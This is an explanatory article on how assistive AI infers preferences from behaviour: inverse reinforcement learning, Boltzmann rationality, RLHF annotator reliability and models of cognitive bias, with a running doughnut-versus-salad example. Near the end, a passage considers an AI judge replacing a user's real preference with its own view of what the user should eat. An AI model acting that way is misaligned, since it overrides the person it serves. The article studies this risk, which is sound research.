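# Modelling human irrationality in assistive AI: telling preferences from mistakes

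## Inferring what people want from what they do

An assistive AI system has to work out what its user wants, largely from what the user does. Suppose Sam buys a doughnut rather than a salad on 8 of 10 afternoons. Sam may prefer doughnuts. Sam may want, on reflection, to eat salad but give in to temptation at the counter. Or Sam may like salad better but not know that the salad bar is open in the afternoon. An assistant that places Sam's food orders has the same record of ten purchases in every case. Yet it should order doughnuts if Sam prefers them, mention the opening hours if Sam doesn't know them, and take a more delicate approach, perhaps asking in the morning, if Sam keeps giving in to temptation.

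People explain each other's behaviour in these same ways. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) showed 31 participants a map on which someone heads for a vegetarian café but turns off and eats at a doughnut shop on the way. Another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the starting point. Some participants wrote that the person didn't know about the closer branch, some that the person liked the second branch better, and some that the temptation was too strong. Ignorance and preference ranked ahead of temptation as explanations.

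### From a reward to a policy

To put the problem in a form a computer can handle, researchers mostly use the Markov decision process, a framework that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify as common ground between economics and machine learning. A *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the time, how hungry Sam is, and whether the salad bar is open. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as buying a doughnut. Each action leads to new states with some probability. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ represents the person's preferences by assigning a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. Ten afternoons of observations suggest that Sam's policy is to buy a doughnut with a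 probability of about 0.8.

Choices have later consequences, so the framework adds up rewards over time and usually counts later ones for less. This is *discounting*. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a policy is worth

$$V = E\left[r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\right].$$

Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 to Sam now and the sluggish hour that follows is worth −4, while a salad is worth 2 now and nothing later. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the doughnut is worth 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 overall, so Sam prefers the salad. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so Sam prefers the doughnut. Even if Sam's rewards are fixed and Sam makes no mistakes, the choice depends on how much weight Sam gives the next hour.

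A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy. An ideal planner would find the policy with the highest total value. A real person's planner includes whatever happens in their head between wanting something and acting, such as forgetting, misjudging, giving in to temptation, or not knowing when a place is open. The assistant never sees this planner, so it relies on a *human model*, which is the planner it assumes the person has.

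Engineers regularly ask the cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths for an up-to-date model of human behaviour that is ready to plug in, but none exists. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) distinguishes two uses for such a model. A forward model predicts behaviour from someone's goals and beliefs, which a robot needs to do to avoid bumping into people. An inverse model infers people's goals from their behaviour, which a robot needs to do to help them. An inverse model contains a forward model, so errors in predicting behaviour become errors about what people want.

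### Running the planner backwards

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour by inverting a human model is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way: it starts with a reward and finds a policy by trial and error.) The cleanest way to do the inversion is the one that Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed in 2007. They treat each observed action as evidence and apply Bayes' rule:

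$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward}).$$

The last term is the prior, what the assistant believed about Sam's tastes before watching. The middle term, the likelihood, depends on the human model. For each candidate reward function, the assistant runs its assumed planner to get a policy, then multiplies together the probabilities that policy gives to Sam's actions. This gives more weight to reward functions that make Sam's actions likely.

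Suppose the assistant assumes that Sam picks the better-liked option with probability 0.8 each afternoon. The probability of eight doughnuts and two salads is then proportional to $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$ if Sam prefers doughnuts, and to $0.2^8 \times 0.8^2$ if Sam prefers salad. The ratio is $4^6$, or 4,096 to 1 in favour of doughnuts. An assistant that began by favouring salad ten to one would end up favouring doughnuts by about 410 to 1.

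Changing only the assistant's model of Sam removes this confidence. If a Sam who prefers salad gives in to temptation on 80% of afternoons, or assumes on 80% of afternoons that the salad bar is closed, the likelihood under "prefers salad" becomes $0.8^8 \times 0.2^2$, the same as under "prefers doughnuts". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the assistant's posterior equals its prior, and even ten thousand afternoons in the same proportions would not change that. The near-certainty in the previous paragraph came almost entirely from the assumption about how Sam decides. The problem is general, because behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors.

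Evans and colleagues built a program that infers people's preferences from their choices. It modelled many possible people, who differed in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they chose and how easily they were tempted. Given three episodes in which someone chose a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, the program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people given the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) judged that the person preferred the café. That margin includes an even split, so the experiment is better evidence that people don't just count choices than that they agree on what the choices mean.

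Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the person's policy doesn't change. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume an expert who is trying to maximise reward, isn't experimenting, and doesn't change with experience. Many users do experiment and change. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender watching someone who tries several genres before discovering a love of thrillers. They prove that an observer who knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time can learn which action is best, but that no method can guarantee recovering how much the person values each option. If Sam were new to the office canteen, an assistant might learn what Sam ends up choosing regularly without learning how close the second choice was.

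### Misattribution

An error in the human model can lead an assistant to infer the wrong reward. *Misattribution* means recording a mistake as a preference, or a preference as a mistake. If Sam wants to eat salad but keeps giving in to doughnuts, an assistant that concludes "Sam likes doughnuts" has recorded a mistake as a preference. Evans and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a person smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A system could predict that person's behaviour very well without identifying what the person values.

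An assistant can just as easily make the opposite error and treat a preference as a mistake. If Sam weighed health against pleasure and chose doughnuts, an assistant that attributes the purchases to weak will and orders salad makes this error. Building more biases into the assistant's model of Sam makes it less likely to take his lapses for preferences but more likely to make this opposite error, so doing so does not obviously reduce misattribution overall.

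### Why not just copy the person?

A simpler assistant could skip the inference and copy Sam, ordering a doughnut four days in five and a salad on the fifth. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behavioural cloning. It doesn't require assuming that the person's actions are any good, but it reproduces temptation and ignorance along with taste. It also helps little when the situation changes. If the doughnut counter shuts and a soup stall opens, Sam's past orders don't cover soup, whereas a reward function over features such as sweetness, warmth and waiting time could at least rank it.

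Ramachandran and Amir make the standard case for learning rewards, which is that a reward is usually the shortest description of a task and the one that transfers best, since a system can compute a new policy from it when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust cite a 2018 demonstration with simulated four-legged robots. After the experimenters disabled two legs, a robot that had learned by an imitation method failed completely, while one with a separately learned reward developed a new crawling gait. The mathematical guarantee behind that success covers only environments without randomness and rewards that depend on the robot's state and not on its actions, and human choices rarely meet those conditions.

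Inferring a reward removes mistakes only if the human model treats them as mistakes. If the model leaves out temptation, the assistant will infer that Sam likes doughnuts and, because it optimises better than Sam does, order them every day. If Sam was in fact giving in to temptation, the copycat would have been the better assistant, since it ordered salad two times in ten.

### What counts as evidence

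Purchases are only one sort of evidence. In what the literature calls a *demonstration*, the person does the task and the system watches. In a *comparison*, the person picks the better of two options. In a *correction*, the person changes something the system was doing, as when Sam edits the order before it goes through. Clicks and other traces people leave online are also evidence, and social networks use them to select the stories and advertisements they display.

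Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one method covers most of these. The system identifies the options the person had, works out what each would have meant for the robot's behaviour, and treats the person's choice as approximately the best one. For instance, someone who switches a robot off has chosen stopping it over letting it carry on, which indicates that the robot's plan was worse than doing nothing. Even shoes lined up by a door count as a choice, because somebody put them there. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, a July 2026 paper, still uses this method, modelling demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and off-switch presses as the same kind of near-rational choice.

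The system often has to guess which options a person was choosing between, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. This happens when the assistant infers that Sam turned down a salad, although Sam didn't know about the salad bar.

Comparisons are the best known of these sources because of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model on people's preferences between a language model's answers, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as the technique behind ChatGPT's initial success and now as the part of a longer training process most concerned with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

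### Two fields with one problem

Economists were the first to study this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began the theory of *revealed preference*, which infers consumers' preferences from what they buy instead of asking about an unobservable inner utility. In engineering, Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem for control systems in 1964. The machine-learning field took shape in 2000, when Ng and Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They saw that many reward functions would fit any given policy, and suggested rules of thumb for choosing one, such as preferring the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from the alternatives.

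Meanwhile, econometricians had been building *dynamic discrete choice* models, which infer preferences from sequences of decisions. In 1987, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 work on one-off choices to sequences. In their August 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust show that the two fields independently arrived at closely related mathematics, and that both use the Boltzmann formula of noisy choice to calculate choice probabilities.

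Economists mostly infer preferences to predict what people would do under policies nobody has tried, while machine-learning researchers more often want a reward for training an agent. One economics study that Rawat and Rust describe estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the country's very high tax on new cars, then calculated that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

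The fields also interpret the formula differently, and this difference matters more for an assistant. In dynamic discrete choice, the person always chooses optimally, and their behaviour looks random only because the observer can't see everything they see. Ramachandran and Amir's version of IRL treats the same randomness as error in choosing. The same data can support either account of Sam's two salads. An economist would assume that Sam had some reason for choosing salad on those afternoons that the data don't show, while the Bayesian IRL system would treat both choices as mistakes.

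### IRL at the scale of Google Maps

Rawat and Rust's example of IRL at scale is Google Maps, where researchers learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and reportedly improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. The original paper, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), reports gains of 15.9% for driving worldwide and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, for which worldwide data did not exist. Both gains are relative to a baseline that picked the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. In absolute terms, the share of driving routes the system got exactly right rose from about 43% to about 50%.

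"Right" here means identical to the route the traveller took. That is a sensible target for a navigation product, but it measures agreement with behaviour, so a system that learned a common wrong turn would score well. The trips also came from people using turn-by-turn navigation, who were presumably following the app's own advice some of the time. Before training, the researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. A loop might be a missed exit or a detour for the view, and by deleting it the researchers decided by hand whether it was a mistake.

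Accuracy also depended on the choice of human model. The most accurate version assumed that travellers consider all possible paths for about ten steps ahead and approximate beyond that. Barnes and colleagues suggest that it did best because people may plan in a similar way. They also concede that, despite their filtering, the system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users prefer. In one of their examples, from Nottingham, the map data marked a road as private because of a gate, but the gate never closes and drivers used the road anyway. To fit the drivers' routes, the system gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved directions there, but the reward reflects an error in the map rather than anything drivers want.

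## Noisy choice and the rationality parameter

If an assistant assumed that Sam always picks the better option, it could explain eight doughnuts and two salads only by supposing that Sam values the two exactly equally. Most systems that infer rewards therefore assume *Boltzmann rationality*, also called noisy rationality, on which better actions are exponentially more likely but any action can occur:

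$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The *rationality parameter* $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1. In physics, the same formula gives the probabilities of a system's energy states, and some papers borrow the physics term "temperature" for $1/\beta$ and use that instead of $\beta$.

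With two options, only the difference in value matters. If $\Delta$ is the value of the doughnut minus the value of the salad,

$$P(\text{doughnut}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}} = \text{logistic}(\beta\Delta).$$

The odds of a doughnut are then $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Sam's odds are 4 to 1, so $\beta\Delta = \ln 4$, or about 1.39.

In this model, people pick the worse of two options less often as the gap in value grows. With $\beta = 1$, they pick it 27% of the time when the gap is 1, 5% when it is 3, and 0.7% when it is 5. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as shrinking every gap. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the temperature lowers a person's chance of labelling a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

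For any positive $\beta$, however low, the person is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one. With Sam's discount factor at 0.5, the doughnut was worth 1 more than the salad, and a $\beta$ of 1.39 would produce about eight doughnuts in ten choices. With it at 0.9, the salad was worth 0.6 more, so we would not expect a majority of doughnuts at any positive $\beta$.

### A strong preference or a steady hand

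Sam's purchases let us estimate only the product $\beta\Delta$. The doughnut is worth 1.39 more than the salad if $\beta$ is 1, and 13.9 more if $\beta$ is 0.1. Sam could be a fairly reliable chooser with a mild preference or an erratic one with a strong preference, and another year of purchases wouldn't show which.

The same holds for any number of options. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the probability of the data unchanged. So does adding a constant to every reward. Many researchers get round this by setting $\beta$ to 1. Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero and rescale them to a standard size, adjusting $\beta$ to compensate. Such conventions amount to choosing a unit of measurement and give no information about how much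 Sam cares.

### Is the noise a mistake?

Economists get the same formula from a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose that each afternoon a random shock $\varepsilon$ raises or lowers the value of each option, and Sam picks whichever option has the higher total. Sam buys the doughnut when

$$\varepsilon_{\text{salad}} - \varepsilon_{\text{doughnut}} < \Delta.$$

Now suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail that statisticians use for extremes such as a year's highest flood. The difference between two draws follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of a doughnut is $1/(1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma})$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the shocks. This is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1/\sigma$, so bigger shocks mean a lower $\beta$. Modellers choose the Gumbel distribution mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call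 it restrictive but note that alternatives such as normally distributed shocks give no formula that can be written down, so the probabilities must be approximated by computer.

The formula can also be derived in other ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Jeon and colleagues' argument from maximum entropy, which picks the most random behaviour consistent with a given level of performance. Some economists derive the formula by assuming that information takes effort to gather. These derivations show that several different assumptions about people lead to the same probabilities, but they don't show that people actually choose this way.

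An assistant still needs to know whether the noise in a person's choices comes from error, as IRL usually assumes, or from passing moods, as in the economists' version, because whether it should step in depends on the answer.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the assistant could order doughnuts every day instead of leaving the choice to Sam. If the noise is error, Sam loses 1.39 units of value on two afternoons in ten, so the takeover would gain Sam about 0.28 a day. If the noise is passing moods, the result depends on the average size of the mood behind each choice, which Rawat and Rust give as $-\sigma \ln P$, where $P$ is the probability of the option chosen. On salad afternoons the mood adds 1.61 to the salad's usual value, which exceeds the 1.39 by which the salad normally trails the doughnut. On doughnut afternoons it adds 0.22 to the doughnut. Following these moods leaves Sam 0.22 a day better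 off than eating doughnuts every day, so the takeover now does harm, even though the data and $\beta$ are the same.

The two traditions can also calculate $Q$ differently. Ramachandran and Amir calculated long-run values as if the person would choose perfectly from the next step onwards, even though in their model the person chooses noisily at every step. The economists' version accounts for the later noise. This makes no difference for a single purchase, but it can for a long route with many turnings, since a road with several easy-to-miss exits is worth less to a driver who expects to miss some.

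### When β changes the answer

If the assistant learns only about Sam, and only from purchases, a wrong $\beta$ stretches or shrinks its estimates of Sam's rewards without changing their ranking. It will order doughnuts whether it estimates that they are worth 1.39 more or 13.9 more.

The value of $\beta$ starts to matter when the assistant has to combine different people's preferences. Suppose Sam shares an order with Ana, who picks salad nine times in ten, and the assistant adds up their values. Ana's $\beta\Delta$ is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, in favour of salad. If both have a $\beta$ of 1, salad wins by 2.20 to 1.39. But if Ana is a more careful chooser, with a $\beta$ of 2 while Sam's is still 1, her preference is only 1.10 and doughnuts win. An assistant that assumes everyone has the same $\beta$ treats more consistent people as if they cared more, which can be unfair to anyone whose choices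 are noisier.

Combining kinds of evidence raises the same problem. Suppose Sam picks doughnuts eight times in ten when standing in the queue, but picks salad seven times in ten when the assistant asks in the morning. If the assistant gives both kinds of choice the same $\beta$, it counts 11 choices in 20 for doughnuts and infers a slight preference for them. If it gives the queue choices a $\beta$ of 0.2 and the morning choices a $\beta$ of 1, it infers a preference for salad. Each choice shifts the estimate by $\beta$ times the probability the model had given the option Sam didn't pick, so a low $\beta$ makes an observation count for less.

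### Estimating β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether estimating $\beta$ separately for each kind of feedback improves reward learning. Most of their experiments used simulated people on a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, with a reward for each of four colours. The simulated people gave demonstrations, compared pairs of routes, or chose where a robot should stop. To estimate $\beta$, the researchers gave each simulated person four reward functions to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback for each. Because they knew the rewards, they could work out $\beta$ from the product of $\beta$ and the reward. They then used this estimate to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback.

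When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated $\beta$ gave much better results than the usual default of 1 and did about as well as the true value. Overestimating people's reliability did a lot of damage, while underestimating it did little.

A wrong $\beta$ only rescales the reward if the reward's overall size is free to change. Ghosal and colleagues fixed that size in advance, so a wrong $\beta$ made the system too confident or not confident enough. They prove that if someone picks an option worse than the best by a gap $g$, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta g}$. With a gap of 1, that limit is 0.37 if the system assumes $\beta = 1$ and about 0.00005 if it assumes $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, a single mistake is therefore nearly enough to rule out the true reward. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting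 ones whatever $\beta$ the system assumes.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern from simulated experts with four levels of reliability, each paired with all four assumed values of $\beta$. Slightly underestimating $\beta$ seemed to work better than overestimating it, though the effect also depended on how much data the system had. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, however, underestimating $\beta$ made the inferred reward values less accurate, even though it barely affected how well the system then behaved. That inaccuracy would matter to an assistant that had to weigh Sam's tastes against Ana's.

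Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately hard, because the grid ran at six steps a second and the marker kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. The comparisons had no time limit. The researchers estimated $\beta$ from four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth.

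Estimating $\beta$ improved the results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already choosing almost perfectly. It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). The data come from 35 trials with only seven people, so I would trust the direction of the results more than the exact p-values.

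The advantage in choosing questions arises because the most informative type of question depends on $\beta$. A demonstration is a choice among a huge number of possible routes, so a careful person's demonstration reveals a lot, but a careless person's will often be one of the many routes that reveal little. A comparison offers only two options, and the system can pick a revealing pair. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative at high $\beta$ and comparisons at low $\beta$, even when the person was equally reliable at both. This counts against the common practice of always starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons.

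All of this depends on calibration with known rewards. An experimenter can make red tiles worth 10 points and see how well someone does, but nobody can set how much Sam likes doughnuts. The assistant could measure how reliably Sam plays a game with invented food scores, but that may have little to do with how reliably Sam chooses when hungry. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave estimating $\beta$ without a known reward as an open problem.

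### One β for every annotator

RLHF usually models its annotators with the two-option Boltzmann formula, where $r$ is the reward for a language model's answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big).$$

Statisticians call the version with $\beta = 1$ the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking from paired comparisons. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the annotators' recorded choices. It usually uses one $\beta$ for everyone, so a choice that an expert spent ten minutes on counts the same as one made by someone clicking through as fast as they can.

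Several recent methods give each annotator their own $\beta$. Shejole and colleagues let it range from 1 for an ideal annotator, through 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, to −1 for someone who reliably picks the worse answer. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the rewards given everyone's current $\beta$ and re-estimating each $\beta$ from how well that person's choices fit those rewards. Annotators whose choices don't fit end up with little weight, and the method outperformed the alternatives they tested when there were many spammers. It doesn't need test questions with known answers, because it compares each annotator's choices with rewards estimated from the whole group.

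This works only if most annotators are reliable. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) shows that reversing the sign of every reward and of every annotator's $\beta$ gives exactly the same probabilities. The data therefore fit equally well whether annotators prefer answer A and report it honestly, or prefer answer B and deliberately report the opposite. A system trained on the wrong version would pursue the opposite of what people want. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own reliability, the probability that the label shows the true preference rather than its reverse. With that many free parameters, the data alone can't determine the true preferences, so the method relies on the assumption that most comparisons are reliable.

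Another approach is to predict an annotator's reliability from what the system knows about them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, make $\beta$ a function of context, which can include age, gender and other demographic details. They prove that their method can recover both this function and the rewards, under conditions that include starting close enough to the true values. The method also needs part of the function to be known in advance. Otherwise, they note, reliability and reward could not be told apart, since again only their product affects the choices.

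Reliability can also vary within a person. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets $\beta$ depend on the state, so that someone can be good at the easy parts of a task and poor at the hard ones. With data from only one person, this addition is redundant because the system can't separate reward from reliability. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share a goal. The method seemed to recover the right values in a small simulated grid, but Lerner didn't manage to run the planned experiments with human data.

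Assuming a shared goal is reasonable when people are playing the same game with the same score, but much less so when they are saying which answer they like. Suppose 90 annotators prefer short answers and 10 prefer long ones. A method that assumes a single reward will infer that short answers are better and may give the other ten a negative $\beta$, as if they were trying to sabotage the data, even though they have made no mistake. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a way to avoid this by letting both the reward and the temperature differ between groups with different values. The system then has to decide how much of each group's behaviour to attribute to taste and how much to noise.

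### Adjusting β for suspected bias

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) set $\beta$ separately for each comparison, based on whether the annotator's answer looks like it was caused by a known cognitive bias. One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

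In their method, a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the recorded preference. The system then sets

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \text{logistic}\big(k(\theta - D)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the threshold at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. With $k = 10$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $D = 0.8$, the result is $\text{logistic}(-3)$, or about 0.05, and the comparison has almost no influence. With $D = 0.2$ it is about 0.95.

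With the settings they used, $\beta$ acted more like an on–off switch, so the method mostly discards comparisons that the judge rates as biased. On their larger dataset, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.4, so $\beta$ dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 as $D$ rose from 0.3 to 0.5. On the smaller one, $k$ was 100, which made the drop steeper.

It is also now more a way of weighting data than a model of how people choose. The judge scores the answer the annotator picked, so the two possible answers to the same question can get different values of $\beta$, and their probabilities needn't add up to 1.

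The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, 21 of them for testing. The larger, which Horter and colleagues call CogBias, has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias, and tested on 2,900 cases. They turned every question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated biased annotators by including three labels favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to fine-tune a language model, Mistral-7B.

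On CogBias, the original language model picked the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed $\beta$ of 1 it did so only 1.8% of the time, since it had learned to give the answer that most labels favoured. With the adjusted $\beta$ it reached 67.6%. The size of the gain depended on how biased the labels were:

| Biased labels per correct label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β adjusted |
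|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1, as we should expect if a constant $\beta$ only rescales the reward. Random values didn't help either. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0%, and performance on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

On BRU, the adjusted $\beta$ gave 49.2% correct answers, about the same as random guessing between the two options (50%). A fixed $\beta$ gave only 9–10%. The adjusted $\beta$ improved on the original model by 8.3 percentage points, but this gain wasn't statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

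Most of the benefit seems to come from the judge identifying the right answer. On CogBias, results improved by over 80 points relative to training with a fixed $\beta$ on each of the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85% accurate, and by at most one point on the four where it was less than 55% accurate. On BRU, Horter and colleagues also tried a version that used only the judge's assessment of whether the question was likely to trigger a bias and ignored the annotator's answer. It got 9.4%, no better than a fixed $\beta$. So the judge has to identify "bank teller and feminist" as the wrong answer to the Linda problem, not just flag the question as one people often get wrong. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues helped it do so by using 20 annotated examples of each bias to find cases where its scores pointed the wrong way, and then reversing them. They also chose $k$ and $\theta$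 to best separate correct from biased answers on a validation set.

This makes the experiment a good test of whether a competent judge can protect a reward model from bad labels, and on CogBias it can. But the experiment can't show that the method recovers people's preferences, because the annotators were simulated and every item had an answer labelled as correct, so mistakes could always be identified. Many of the judgements RLHF is used for have no such answer, such as whether a user ought to prefer the warmer of two replies.

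We also have no independent record of what Sam really prefers for lunch. Suppose a judge treats doughnuts as a sign of temptation and gives each doughnut purchase a $D$ of 0.8 and each salad purchase a $D$ of 0.1. With $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, eight doughnut purchases together carry less weight than one salad purchase, so the assistant concludes that Sam prefers salad. That conclusion is right if Sam was giving in to temptation, but if Sam just likes doughnuts, the judge has replaced Sam's preference with its own view of what Sam should eat. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational.

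### Errors that don't cancel out

With a fixed, positive $\beta$, the Boltzmann model treats errors as random scatter around what the person wants. If Sam sometimes picks salad by accident and sometimes a doughnut, more data will reveal which one Sam prefers. But an error that consistently favours one option looks exactly like a preference, and the more often it happens, the stronger the preference looks. If temptation got worse and Sam bought doughnuts 95% of the time, $\beta\Delta$ would rise from 1.39 to 2.94. The assistant would conclude that Sam's preference for doughnuts over salad had more than doubled, even though only Sam's self-control had changed.

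Lowering $\beta$ can help, depending on the bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who cared too little about the future, focused on the most intense moments of an experience, or were too optimistic or pessimistic. They then inferred rewards as if these people were merely noisy. For people who were both short-sighted and focused on intense moments, the system lost 37% of the achievable improvement over random behaviour with the default $\beta$, 11% with an estimated $\beta$, and 5% when given the true biases. A lower $\beta$ made the system less confident in the wrong reward. For optimism and pessimism, however, estimating $\beta$ made no difference, and the results got worse as the bias grew.

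Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that researchers need to replace the Boltzmann model with a more realistic one. How people give feedback depends on who they are, what they know, the setting, and how tired or motivated they are. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and a novice who couldn't demonstrate a task may still be able to judge whether someone else did it well. The position paper proposes research questions rather than reporting experiments, and Lindner and El-Assady admit that better models will probably make learning harder. Simple models are attractive mainly because they keep the problem manageable.

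Some of what they ask for would fit inside the Boltzmann model, since $\beta$ can vary with the person, the setting and the time of day. A consistent bias is harder to accommodate. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes an alternative model that allows for systematic errors, argues that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain someone's behaviour even when we know what they want, we can't use it to infer what they want from their behaviour. Suppose we knew that Sam would rather eat salad. For any positive $\beta$, the model would predict salad on at least half of all afternoons, but Sam buys it on two in ten.

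## Systematic biases and how they are modelled

Random errors cancel out as data accumulate, but a systematic bias persists because it repeats in a predictable direction. Suppose Sam prefers salad but picks a doughnut by accident 40% of the time. Doughnuts will outnumber salads in about 17% of ten-afternoon records, but in only about 2% of hundred-afternoon records. If temptation raises the share of doughnuts to 80%, they will outnumber salads in 97% of ten-afternoon records and in practically every hundred-afternoon record. To correct for temptation, the assistant needs a mathematical description of it in its human model.

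### One equation, many biases

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe biases as changes to the Bellman equation, which defines ideal planning in a Markov decision process:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big].$$

In words, the value of a situation is what the person can expect from the best available action: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, averaged over the possible outcomes. (The reward here can also depend on the next state $s'$.) A program can solve the equation by guessing the values, putting the guesses into the right-hand side to get better ones, and repeating until they stop changing. Changing one part of the equation and solving it the same way gives a planner with a particular bias.

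| Part of the equation | Altered version | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that gives better actions more weight, as set by $\beta$ | Random errors (the Boltzmann model) |
| Transition probabilities | Each $P$ becomes $P^n$, rescaled to add up to 1 | Illusion of control, if $n$ is above 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Each $P$ is multiplied by $e^{\omega(r+\gamma V)}$ and rescaled | Optimism if $\omega$ is positive, pessimism if negative |
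| Reward | A gain of $x$ counts as $\log(1+x)$, a loss of $x$ as $-c\log(1+x)$ | Loss aversion, if $c$ is above 1 |
| Sum of present and future | The larger of $r$ and $(1-\alpha)r+\alpha V$ | Attending only to peaks, as $\alpha$ nears 1 |
| Discounting | A smaller $\gamma$, or planning only $h$ steps ahead | Myopia |
| Discounting | $(r+V)/(1+kV)$ | Hyperbolic discounting |

People under the illusion of control think they can influence chance events. If an action works 70% of the time and $n = 2$, they plan as if it worked 84% of the time. Optimists overestimate the probability of outcomes they want. With $\omega = 1$, they treat an even chance of gaining 2 or nothing as an 88% chance of gaining 2.

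Loss aversion makes people turn down good bets. An even chance of winning 10 or losing 5 is worth 2.5 on average, but with $c = 2$ the win counts as 2.40 and the loss as −3.58, so the person refuses. The logarithm also makes the modelled person insensitive to scale, since a gain of 20 counts for only 27% more than a gain of 10. Someone who attends only to peaks would rather have one course worth 5 and three worth nothing than four courses worth 3 each.

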